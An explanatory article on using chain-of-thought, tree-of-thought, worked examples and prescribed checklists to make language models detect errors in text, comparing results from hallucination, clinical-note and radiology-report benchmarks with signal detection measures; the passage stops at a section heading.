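# Chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting for detecting errors in text and model outputs

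## What it means to detect an error, and how detection is scored

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People increasingly use these models to check writing, including company reports, medical notes, scientific papers, and the answers of other language models. Those answers need checking because models produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that their sources do not support. A detector is a language model together with its prompt, the instructions that tell it to look for errors. Changing the prompt produces a different detector, which is sometimes better and sometimes only flags more text without being more accurate.

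A direct prompt asks for a verdict, such as "error" or "no error", without asking for reasoning first. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning in one sequence before the verdict, and that reasoning becomes part of the input for the verdict. Tree-of-thought prompting has the model produce several lines of reasoning, judge them, and continue with or choose the best. An outside program usually runs this search, but a one-response tree prompt asks the model to give several hypotheses and choose among them in the same answer.

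### The task

Here is a document short enough to check by hand, invented for the purpose:

> Revenue rose from €400 million in 2024 to €424 million in 2025. That is growth of 8%. During 2025 the company closed 5 of its 20 shops.

The second sentence is wrong, since 24 divided by 400 is 6%. The third is true, though it looks odd beside rising revenue. A good detector flags the second sentence but not the third.

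Tests differ in how much the detector must report about an error. *MEDEC* (2024), a collection of clinical notes, has three subtasks: say whether the note contains an error, give the number of the faulty sentence, and write a corrected one. For the revenue document, the right answers would be "yes", "sentence 2" and "growth of 6%". Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the same subtasks in English, Arabic and Chinese in *MedErrBench*. A harder task is to find every error in a long text. He, Gu and colleagues (2026) set this task in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, using Chinese financial documents with about four errors each. They give credit only when the detector both extracts the faulty sentence and names the right type of error.

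A yes-or-no answer is the easiest to score but the least informative. A detector that answers "yes" to the revenue document gets full marks even if it mistakes the shop closures for the error. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination tests, point out that one can combine answers that locate errors into a verdict on the whole text, but cannot recover the locations from that verdict. They also warn against comparing scores across levels of detail. In one of their illustrations, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference answer marks characters, words, named entities or whole sentences.

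Tests also differ in what makes a statement wrong. In some, the error is a contradiction within the text. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changes "a 2.25× speed-up" to "a 2.5× speed-up" in one part of a paper and leaves the original figure in the results. He and colleagues give the example of a report that claims 10.9% growth in its opening while a later table shows 5.7%. Other tests judge the text against a source that the detector also receives. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim in a peer review as hallucinated if the paper under review does not support it.

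Other errors contradict facts outside the text. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for published AI papers, built with OpenAI's GPT-5. It flagged a sentence that gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs, when the real figure is about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the knowledge must have come from the model's training. The 8% in the revenue document is another kind of error, which the reader has to do a calculation to detect.

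The same statement can pass one of these standards and fail another. It may be true but unsupported by the supplied source, or faithful to the source but false because the source is wrong, as Belikova and Rykov note. The prompt "find the errors" does not specify which standard to apply. Written reasoning should also help more with some kinds of error than others, since a few lines of working can carry out a division but cannot supply a fact that the model does not have.

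### Inserted and natural errors

Scoring a detector requires knowing where the errors are. One way to know is to insert them. An inserted error is a deliberate change to a correct text. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had language models invalidate a central claim in each of several hundred machine-learning papers. Ma and colleagues started from medical exam questions and wrote two versions of each clinical note, one based on the right answer and one on a plausible wrong answer. A natural error is one that a writer or model made without being asked to. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, had experts label such errors in responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

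Inserting errors is popular largely because it is convenient. Natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), whereas whoever inserts an error knows exactly where it is. Natural errors also become rarer as models improve. *OptArgus* (2026), which covers mathematical models of optimization problems, leaves GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its natural test set because they would have made too few mistakes to study.

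However, inserted errors may not resemble real ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) includes both kinds in long image captions, and models did much worse on the real errors. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached an F1 score (defined below; 1 is perfect) of 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 fell from 0.45 to 0.07. The size of this gap may not carry over from captions to plain text, such as reports. The results also suggest that the ranking of models holds up better than their scores, so inserted errors are more useful for comparing detectors than for estimating how many errors a detector will miss in practice.

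Even a carefully built test set can have a different mix of errors from real documents. He and colleagues compared their documents with 50 real ones and found similar numbers of errors per document, 4.2 in theirs and 3.7 in the real ones. But errors that require reasoning across the document made up 26.8% of the errors in their set and 17.8% of those in the real documents, because they deliberately balanced the categories. GPT-4o also wrote their errors, helped to filter them, and then came first among the detectors they tested. It may have come first because it is better at detecting errors, or because it had written these ones.

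Inserting a falsehood can also leave traces, and a detector may learn to spot those instead of the falsehood. *PARALLAX* (2026) attributes much of the reported progress in hallucination detection to such artifacts of how the datasets were built. In four of six widely used datasets, these artifacts raised AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by up to 0.43. Some detectors in that study read a model's internal activations and use no prompt, so the figure does not transfer directly to prompted detectors.

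An insertion test also treats all the text its builder did not change as correct, but published writing is seldom free of errors. The GPT-5 checker of Bianchi and colleagues flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 papers from leading AI venues. Human experts reviewed 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. If those papers had served as the "correct" text in an insertion test, most of the confirmed flags would have counted as false alarms.

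Natural errors avoid these problems, but nobody knows how many there are. Experts can check what a detector flagged, but to find what it missed they must search the whole text themselves. Bianchi and colleagues therefore used both kinds of test. The 83.2% comes from natural errors in 60 papers. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers to measure what share of errors the checker catches, and it caught 60%. Each number is sound for what it measures, but the two describe different errors in different papers. Combining them into one score would assume that planted and natural mistakes are equally hard to find.

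Some test builders let a model make its own mistakes but create conditions that cause many of them, such as withholding the passage it needs to answer a question. Belikova and Rykov call these tests semi-natural and caution that they overrepresent the kind of failure those conditions provoke.

### Recall, false alarms and precision

In a test made of separate statements, some wrong and some correct, the detector flags or passes each one. Recall, written H for "hit rate", is the share of wrong statements that the detector flags. The false positive rate, F, is the share of correct statements that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are wrong.

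H and F each look at one kind of item only, so neither depends on how common errors are. Precision does. If p is the share of items that are wrong, then the detector correctly flags a share pH of all items and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)F, which gives

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

Suppose a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% checks 1,000 statements, of which 50 are wrong. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong statements and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Of its 135 flags, 40 are right, so its precision is about 30%. Although its recall and false positive rate seem respectable, a person who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong about 70% of the time.

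When errors are this rare, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 30% to 34%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 46%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because the detector scores 89.5%, while a program that never flags anything scores 95%.

Many studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

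F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a detector cannot make up for low precision with high recall. But F1 still depends on p, because precision does. The table keeps the detector fixed at 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate and changes only how common errors are. Its last column gives the F1 of a program that flags every item.

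| Share of items that are wrong | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 72.7% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 29.6% | 43.2% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

A test that pairs each faulty text with its correct version is half faulty by design, which puts it in the top row. Flagging every item in such a test gives 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7%. A cautious detector that catches half the errors and wrongly flags one correct item in ten has a higher precision, 83.3%, but a lower F1, 62.5%. A prompt that only makes a model more likely to say "error" can therefore raise F1 on a balanced test without making the model better at telling faulty text from correct text.

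Natural errors often occur in far fewer than half of items, so a detector can have perfect recall and still raise mostly false alarms. A detector that Lin and colleagues trained only on inserted errors found every hallucination that experts had marked in authentic peer reviews. If 1% of reviews contained a hallucination, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged 10% of the sound reviews would have a precision of about 9%, meaning that about nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms.

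When a test asks for a list of errors in a long document, F has no obvious denominator. The detector may flag any stretch of text, so there is no fixed number of correct items it could have wrongly flagged. Precision and recall can still be calculated, and He and colleagues report those. Xi and colleagues instead limit the answer to ten excerpts, so a detector can't succeed by quoting the whole paper.

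### Discrimination and threshold

A detector that flags more items usually catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. A measure of whether it has improved must therefore separate discrimination (how well it distinguishes wrong items from correct ones, regardless of how readily it flags them) from threshold (how much evidence it needs before flagging an item). Psychologists made this distinction decades ago for human observers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recall that radiologists used to classify the same X-ray differently, partly because some called an image abnormal more readily than others.

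Signal detection theory supposes that every item arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong items arouse more on average, but both kinds vary, so their amounts form two overlapping bell curves. The detector flags whatever lies above its threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Its symbol is d′, read "d prime":

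d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve's area below it. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A detector that flags wrong and correct items equally often has a d′ of 0 no matter how many items it flags, and the program that flags everything is the extreme case.

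The position of the threshold is

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The value of c is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two peaks, negative when the detector is biased toward flagging, and positive when it is biased against flagging. For the detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. These values indicate decent discrimination and a slight bias against flagging.

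In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, H is 93.3% and F is 30.9%, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation, with nothing else changed, gives the second row of this table.

| Detector | H | F | d′ | c | F1, half of items wrong | F1, 5% of items wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to flag | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 83% | 24% |
| Reluctant | 69.1% | 6.7% | 2.0 | +0.5 | 79% | 47% |

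The two discriminate equally well. By F1 the quick one wins on a balanced test and loses badly when errors are rare.

Language models differ in this way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when models choose to call a software tool, which is a yes-or-no decision like flagging an error. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost equal balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two kinds of item), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues add that a c calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on each test's mix of examples. It is therefore reasonable to compare c for two prompts on the same items, but not across different tests.

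The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes with the threshold, and a single pair of H and F cannot reveal the problem. Asking the detector to rate its suspicion on a scale helps, because one can then compute H and F at every threshold and plot H against F. AUROC is the area under that curve. Rates of exactly 0 or 100% are also a problem because they make z infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of wrong and correct items, so that 20 errors caught out of 20 count as 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

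A setting that seems to control only the threshold can also affect discrimination. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that temperature, which governs how random a model's choice of words is, changed both on factual questions. A change of prompt could do the same, and readers can't tell whether it did from recall alone or F1 alone.

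## Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict

The simplest chain-of-thought prompt adds a sentence such as "think step by step" to a direct prompt. This version is called zero-shot because the prompt contains no worked examples. An ordinary few-shot prompt includes examples that pair an input with its output. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes chain-of-thought prompting as putting the reasoning between the two. For a detector, each example would be a document, a series of checks on it, and the verdict.

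Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a few examples with written reasoning, which improved their performance on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on a collection of math word problems. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that "Let's think step by step" also worked without any examples. Both papers studied solving problems rather than finding errors in finished text. By early 2023, *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) had used the same sentence for error detection, in a prompt that asked ChatGPT whether a summary was consistent with its source.

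### What written steps can and cannot do

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. Take the revenue document again, which wrongly describes a rise from €400 million to €424 million as growth of 8%. A direct prompt might be "Which sentence is wrong? Reply with its number or 'none'." The first thing the model writes is then the verdict, so it has to subtract, divide and compare the result with 8% before it has written anything down. A chain-of-thought prompt adds "Check each sentence step by step, then answer." A good response would be:

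> Revenue rose by 424 − 400 = 24 million euros. 24 / 400 = 0.06, so growth was 6%. Sentence 2 has 8%, which does not match. Closing 5 of 20 shops leaves 15, and nothing in the text contradicts that. Answer: sentence 2.

Each step is easy given the one before it. Once the model has written "24", it only has to divide by 400, and once it has written "6%", it only has to compare two numbers. Written steps can also help with contradictions between distant parts of a text, because the model can copy both figures out next to each other and then only has to compare them.

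Wrong steps also become input to the verdict. If the model writes that 24 / 400 is 0.08, its verdict will probably be "none". It may also reason that a company that closes a quarter of its shops ought to lose revenue, and flag the third sentence, which is true. If revenue in 2024 had really been €410 million, reasoning about these three sentences would not reveal it unless the model knew the figure from its training.

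The order of verdict and reasoning matters too. If the prompt asks for the verdict first, the reasoning cannot change it, because the model has already written it. Such a prompt is a direct prompt with an explanation added, even though its output may look like a chain of thought.

### Tests on answers and summaries

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, ran an early test that separates missing facts from contradictions fairly well. They had ChatGPT write 30,000 hallucinated outputs for three tasks: answering questions, holding a conversation about known facts, and summarizing news articles. For each item, they then showed ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) either the correct or the hallucinated output, chosen at random, and asked whether it contained a hallucination. One question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The correct answer is "Conservative"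 and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party". A reader who doesn't know who opened the building cannot work out which is right.

| Prompt (accuracy of ChatGPT, 2023) | Questions | Conversation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 62.6% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| With reasoning steps | 59.6% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 76.8% | 73.8% | not tested |

Step-by-step reasoning helped only with summaries, where the model was given the source article and could check the summary against it. On questions, reasoning lowered accuracy by 3 points, while supplying the relevant facts raised it by 14.

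Even the gain on summaries may not reflect better discrimination. With the direct prompt, ChatGPT missed 3,868 hallucinated summaries. If the test covered 10,000 summaries and about half were hallucinated, ChatGPT caught only about 23% of the hallucinated ones and flagged about 6% of the correct ones. A detector that flags so few summaries can become more accurate just by flagging more. Under the signal detection model from the previous section, moving the threshold midway between the two peaks would have raised accuracy to about 66% with no change in discrimination. ChatGPT reached 61.2% with reasoning, so a change in threshold alone could explain the gain.

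*HaluEval* also contains 5,000 real ChatGPT responses labelled by people. These would be a better guide to natural errors, but the paper gives two different accuracies for the direct prompt on them, 79.4% and 86.2%. This makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement the 86.5% with reasoning is.

In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) compared more models and also tested putting the verdict before or after the reasoning. They used 150 one-sentence summaries of news articles from FactCC, an older collection. Of these, 25 were correct and 125 had an inserted error, such as a changed date, name or number. Twelve models received all four kinds of prompt in the table, but the table shows only the six that scored best on the direct prompt. The score is balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 50%.

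| Model | Direct | One to three worked examples | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict, then evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 90.1% | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.3% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 82.3% | 75.5% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.3% | 78.4% | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| Bard | 79.3% | 72.3% | 82.0% | 71.9% |
| Claude 1.3 | 76.4% | 83.9% | 79.7% | 77.2% |

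Reasoning before the verdict improved eight of the twelve models, but the average gain was only 0.7 points, and GPT-4 lost 5.6 points and PaLM 2 Bison 9.2. With only 25 correct summaries, one extra false alarm lowers balanced accuracy by 2 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

Reasoning first did better than verdict first for ten of the twelve models, as one would expect if writing out the steps helps. (According to the paper's text, verdict first did better for eight of the twelve, but its table contradicts this.) However, GPT-4 scored 13 points lower with the verdict-first prompt than with the direct one. Evidence written after a verdict cannot change it, so the drop must have another cause, perhaps the wording of the prompt, the examples in some versions of it, or the program that extracted the answers. The drop is larger than the effect of reasoning on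 any of the twelve models, so comparing one direct prompt with one chain-of-thought prompt gives only weak evidence about reasoning itself.

Laban and colleagues then built a larger and harder test, SummEdits, with 6,348 summaries from ten fields, including law, podcasts and Shakespeare's plays. An annotator first checks a summary against its source, ChatGPT makes many small edits to it, and the same annotator judges whether each edit introduced an error. Correct and incorrect summaries are both edited this way, so a detector gains little from noticing traces of editing. But the team ran SummEdits only with a direct prompt, partly because GPT-4 had done best with one on FactCC, so the main results, 82.4% for GPT-4 and 90.9% for people, don't measure the effect of chain-of-thought prompting. Edited summaries remained difficult for somewhat later models. On *SummExecEdit* (2024), a similar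 successor, the best detector was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 73%.

### Finding the first wrong step

Unlike these tests, *BIG-Bench Mistake* shows how reasoning affects false alarms. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test, which is built from natural errors. Google's PaLM 2 solved five kinds of problem in numbered steps, and people marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution, except in one task where a program did most of the marking. In one solution, PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically and drops "hypochlorite" from the list in step 4. The word is back in the final answer, which is correct, but the right verdict is still "step 4". The test has 2,186 solutions, and a detector gets credit for each one only if it names the exact step or correctly reports that there is no mistake.

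Tyen and colleagues compared three prompts, each with three worked examples. The first shows the whole solution and asks directly for the number of the wrong step. The second goes through the solution one step at a time and asks directly whether each step is correct. The third also goes one step at a time but asks the model to reason before each verdict. GPT-4 scored 39.8% with the first, 52.9% with the second and 43.4% with the third. Checking one step at a time therefore helped GPT-4, but reasoning before each verdict removed most of the gain. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and PaLM 2, reasoning changed the score by a point or less.

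Most of the solutions contain a mistake, so overall accuracy barely reflects false alarms. The next table therefore splits GPT-4's results for the two prompts that go one step at a time into faulty and correct solutions. "Located" is the share of faulty solutions in which GPT-4 named the right step, and the false positive rate is the share of correct solutions in which it reported a mistake.

| Task | Located, direct | Located, with reasoning | False positive rate, direct | False positive rate, with reasoning |
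|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 63% | 92% | 18% | 20% |
| Arithmetic | 42% | 45% | 53% | 73% |
| Matching brackets | 41% | 44% | 21% | 86% |
| Sorting words | 39% | 31% | 18% | 41% |
| Logical deduction | 67% | 11% | 0% | 100% |

In the object-tracking task, where each step is a small update to a written record of who holds what, reasoning let GPT-4 find far more mistakes with almost no additional false alarms. In arithmetic and bracket matching, reasoning mostly added false alarms, and in the other two tasks GPT-4 also located fewer mistakes. The false positive rates are rough because most tasks had only a few dozen correct solutions, and logical deduction had six.

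Tyen and colleagues suggest that false alarms are common because every extra output gives the model another chance to report a mistake. This is consistent with the difference between asking one question per solution and one per step. But it does not explain why reasoning raised the false alarm rate further, because both prompts in the table ask one question per step. With reasoning, GPT-4 must also have become more likely to reject any given correct step. The increase could have been small, since solutions to the bracket problems averaged 24.5 steps. If false alarms at different steps are independent, a rate of 1% per step would flag about 21% of correct solutions, and a rate of 8% would flag about 86%. False alarms would accumulate in the same way for a detector that checks a long report sentence by sentence.

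False alarms can also lower the share of mistakes the detector locates. Its answer is the first step it rejects, so a false alarm at step 3 keeps it from reporting a real mistake at step 10.

Newer models do much better on this test. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran it on reasoning models, which reason at length before answering without being told to. OpenAI's o3 scored between 83% and 92% on four of the tasks and 64% on sorting words. The paper compares these results with GPT-4's scores from the whole-solution prompt, which was GPT-4's weakest prompt overall. Against GPT-4's best prompt for each task, o3 is still 15 to 47 points ahead on four tasks. On tracking objects, o3 scored 92.0%, only slightly above the 90.7% GPT-4 reached in 2023 when the prompt asked it to reason. The paper gives a single accuracy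 for each task, so readers cannot tell whether the false alarms have gone away.

### Clinical notes

The 2024 MEDIQA-CORR competition asked teams to detect errors in clinical notes from the MEDEC collection. Each note is either correct or contains one inserted error. Wu, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *KnowLab_AIMed at MEDIQA-CORR 2024*, entered a detector based on GPT-4 and what they called chain-of-thought prompts. It came third, with 69.4% accuracy at deciding whether a note contained an error and 61.9% at finding the faulty sentence.

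For each note, the detector uses a search program to retrieve the four most similar notes from the training data as worked examples. It then prompts GPT-4 to look for any error. If GPT-4 finds none, three more prompts direct it to interventions, diagnoses and management decisions. The process stops as soon as GPT-4 reports an error, and the note passes only if GPT-4 finds no error with any of the prompts.

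The three later prompts do describe steps. The one on diagnoses, for example, has the model first consider the usual indicators of the diagnosis and then evaluate the patient's symptoms and test results. But it also limits the output to an error flag and a sentence number, with the instruction "don't output other words". GPT-4 does not reason before answering unless prompted to, so it presumably wrote no reasoning that could inform the verdict. This entry is therefore better evidence about specific instructions and repeated attempts than about chain-of-thought prompting as defined here.

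Wu and colleagues report that adding these prompts improved accuracy on one set of validation notes, with two, three, four or five examples. This may be because the instructions were good, or because GPT-4 had more chances to flag each note. If each of four prompts wrongly flagged 10% of correct notes, independently of the others, together they would flag 34% of them. Accuracy can still improve despite these false alarms when about half the notes in a test are faulty. Wu and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

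Their second method did include written reasons in the prompt. GPT-4 first explained briefly why each training note was right or wrong, and the team added these explanations to the worked examples. They ran the prompt three times per note with different examples and took the majority verdict. The method scored 65.4%, 4 points below the first, though it also had to handle detection and correction in a single prompt.

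### Worked examples as a rival to reasoning

Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, used prompts without reasoning instructions and varied only the examples. They gave models zero, one or ten examples, either picked at random from the training notes or retrieved for their similarity to the note under review. The test set had 475 faulty notes and 450 correct ones. The paper reports GPT-4.1's accuracy and false positive rate, which are enough to calculate recall and d′, the measure of discrimination.

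| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 27.7% | 64% | 0.95 |
| One, random | 70.2% | 26.9% | 67% | 1.07 |
| Ten, random | 71.2% | 24.4% | 67% | 1.14 |
| One, retrieved | 71.7% | 25.2% | 69% | 1.16 |
| Ten, retrieved | 72.9% | 21.1% | 67% | 1.25 |

Compared with no examples, every row has both higher recall and fewer false alarms, which a change of threshold alone cannot produce. GPT-4.1 became better at telling faulty notes from correct ones. Retrieving ten similar notes instead of picking ten at random left recall where it was and removed about one false alarm in seven. (The paper's abstract says that random examples increased false positives, but the figures for GPT-4.1 show a decrease.)

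Ahmed and colleagues attribute the improvement to retrieved notes that are correct and resemble the one under review. Without these notes, models often flagged routine statements, such as one saying that a patient had started a common drug. This explanation seems plausible, but the examples may also help because they come from the same collection as the test notes, and so show the model what an inserted error in that collection tends to look like. That knowledge would not help in a hospital, where errors arise naturally.

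The practical gain is also modest. If 5% of real notes contained an error and the rates stayed the same, ten retrieved examples would raise GPT-4.1's precision from 11% to 14%.

GPT-5, a reasoning model, had almost the same accuracy as GPT-4.1 with ten random examples, 71.1%, but detected errors very differently. It flagged 96% of the faulty notes and, by the same calculation, about 55% of the correct ones. Ten retrieved examples lowered its false positive rate to about 48% and reduced its recall by only one point. Two doctors who each reviewed part of the test set reached accuracies of 79.6% and 71.6%.

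The clinical studies cannot show whether examples help more than an instruction to reason, because Ahmed and colleagues had no prompt that asked for reasoning, and Wu and colleagues gave examples to every version of their detector. The FactCC comparison had both kinds of prompt, and its results were mixed. Seven of the twelve models did better with an instruction to reason than with one to three examples, but GPT-4 did better with examples, and best with neither.

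I would still try examples first for clinical notes, because we have direct evidence that they reduce false alarms and none that reasoning instructions do. But examples don't guarantee fewer false alarms. All the *BIG-Bench Mistake* prompts already contained three worked examples, and asking GPT-4 to reason still raised its false positive rate on every task.

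## Giving the model a fixed sequence of checks

"Think step by step" leaves the model to decide what the steps are. A prompt can also prescribe them, setting out what to check and in what order. For the revenue document, a prescribed procedure might be:

> 1. Recalculate every percentage from the figures given. 2. Compare each figure with every other mention of it. 3. List the sentences that failed a check.

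A model that follows this procedure has to recalculate the growth rate, and no step prompts it to consider why a company with rising revenue is closing shops. The procedure makes the model reason in writing, but it also tells the model which errors to expect, which might help even without the reasoning. Most studies add both at once, so it is hard to tell which one affected the results. Prescribed steps don't always help. Kamoi and colleagues found no benefit from human-written evaluation steps for checking model responses.

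Much of the evidence comes from radiology. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what the images show, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. The two can contradict each other in predictable ways, so a list of checks is fairly easy to write.

### RadCoT

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RadCoT*, wrote a prompt that follows the way radiologists review a report. It has six steps:

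1. Anatomical correctness: organs, left and right, and spatial relationships.
2. Measurement consistency: sizes, units and numbers of lesions.
3. Correlation between sections: whether different parts of the report, and different imaging planes, agree.
4. Findings–impression alignment: whether the impression carries over the key lesions, measurements and qualifiers such as "possible".
5. Clinical completeness: whether a critical structure or an expected follow-up recommendation is missing.
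6. Terminology accuracy: whether the terms are standard and unambiguous.

The model then lists the errors, with the reasoning that led to each. The standard prompt, used for comparison, tells the model to read the report and list any errors with brief explanations.

The test set had 1,200 reports from one hospital, divided equally among X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. Of these, 900 contained a total of 1,170 naturally occurring errors, which the hospital had recorded in routine quality checks and three radiologists reviewed again for the study. The other 300 had no errors. Li and colleagues fixed the six steps before testing and ran seven models, all released in 2024, with both prompts.

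| Mean of seven models | Standard prompt | RadCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| F1, all errors | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1, typographical | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| F1, numerical | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| F1, omission or insertion | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| F1, interpretation | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| F1, findings–impression discrepancy | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The rise in overall F1 was statistically significant (p = 0.003). GPT-4o scored highest, rising from 0.88 to 0.93. Llama 3.3 70B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, reached 0.89 with RadCoT, about the same as GPT-4o with the standard prompt. Processing took 68% longer on average. GPT-4o's processing time rose from 15 to 22 seconds per report, still much shorter than the 3 to 8 minutes a manual review takes.

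Precision and recall both rose. On 1,170 errors, the averages imply roughly 90 more errors found and 90 fewer false alarms, which a change of threshold alone could not produce. However, a flag counted as correct only if it also put the error in the right category. If a model flagged the right sentence but called a numerical error typographical, this was scored as both a false alarm and a miss. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better labelling rather than better detection.

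The size of the gain is also uncertain because the published numbers are inconsistent, though they all show that RadCoT helped. The seven models' RadCoT scores average 0.88, not 0.85. With both prompts, the overall F1 is higher than the F1 for every error type except numerical errors, which make up only 16% of the total. Pooling the types should give an overall F1 of about 0.7 for the standard prompt and 0.8 for RadCoT.

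### Reasoning or a better list?

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but didn't include the radiology steps. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.88 with the standard prompt, 0.898 with this free-reasoning prompt and 0.930 with RadCoT. Free reasoning therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and the six steps for the rest. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 rose by a similar amount when the steps were added, from 0.857 with free reasoning to 0.892 with RadCoT.

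This still doesn't show whether GPT-4o had to work through the six steps or only had to know what they were. A prompt that lists the checks but asks for the errors straight away would help answer that. The results by error type are weak evidence that RadCoT did more than name the errors to look for. Results for interpretation errors improved as much as those for any other type, even though no step is specifically for them. The evidence is weak because the steps overlap with the error categories. For example, one of the paper's interpretation errors is a large lung mass for which the impression recommends only observation, and step 4 could catch that.

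A list of error types can work well without reasoning steps. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, listed nearly the same five error types as RadCoT, added "other" errors, and asked for a brief table. GPT-4o found 88% of 397 inserted errors. Four models each read 20 error-free reports and raised one false alarm in total, not counting suggestions for improvement.

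But a similar list worked badly on Chinese emergency radiology reports. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt defined five error types, and GPT-4o found only 33% of 127 inserted errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, found 51%. Listing error types therefore doesn't guarantee high recall, but the results don't show why the list did so much worse than in the other study, because both the language and the errors were different.

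Shen and colleagues then added six example reports to the prompt, five of them with errors, and tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 reports. Its recall rose from 61% to 84%, while the share of reports with a false alarm rose only from 4% to 5%. With the examples, it found all 12 omissions, up from 3 when the prompt only defined them. Grok 3's recall hardly improved, from 53% to 56%. For some models, an example of an error type may be more useful than a description of it.

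Telling a model what to compare can also help outside medicine. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, one prompt asked for a peer review of a research paper. A second also told the models to check numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and claims about figures against the figures. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large together caught 22.2% of inserted errors with this instruction and 12.1% without it. The study doesn't report how many false criticisms the instruction added, so the models may simply have become more critical.

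In these studies the list changes from one prompt to another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to holding it constant in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*. They inserted 7,306 errors of 25 types into 488 Chinese technical standards, about 15 per document. In the simpler setup, one model reviews the whole document using the full list of types. The other setup adds separate prompts for particular groups of errors and particular types, ordinary software that scans for violations of simple rules, and a last stage that merges the results.

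Dividing the work raised GPT-5.5's recall from 51% to 73% and Claude Fable 5's from 50% to 70%. Human experts reached 83%. Both setups had the list, so knowing what to look for cannot explain the gain. But the divided version also reads each document many more times and uses the software scans. The main results don't include precision, so the extra recall may have come with more false alarms.

### Reviewing one sentence at a time

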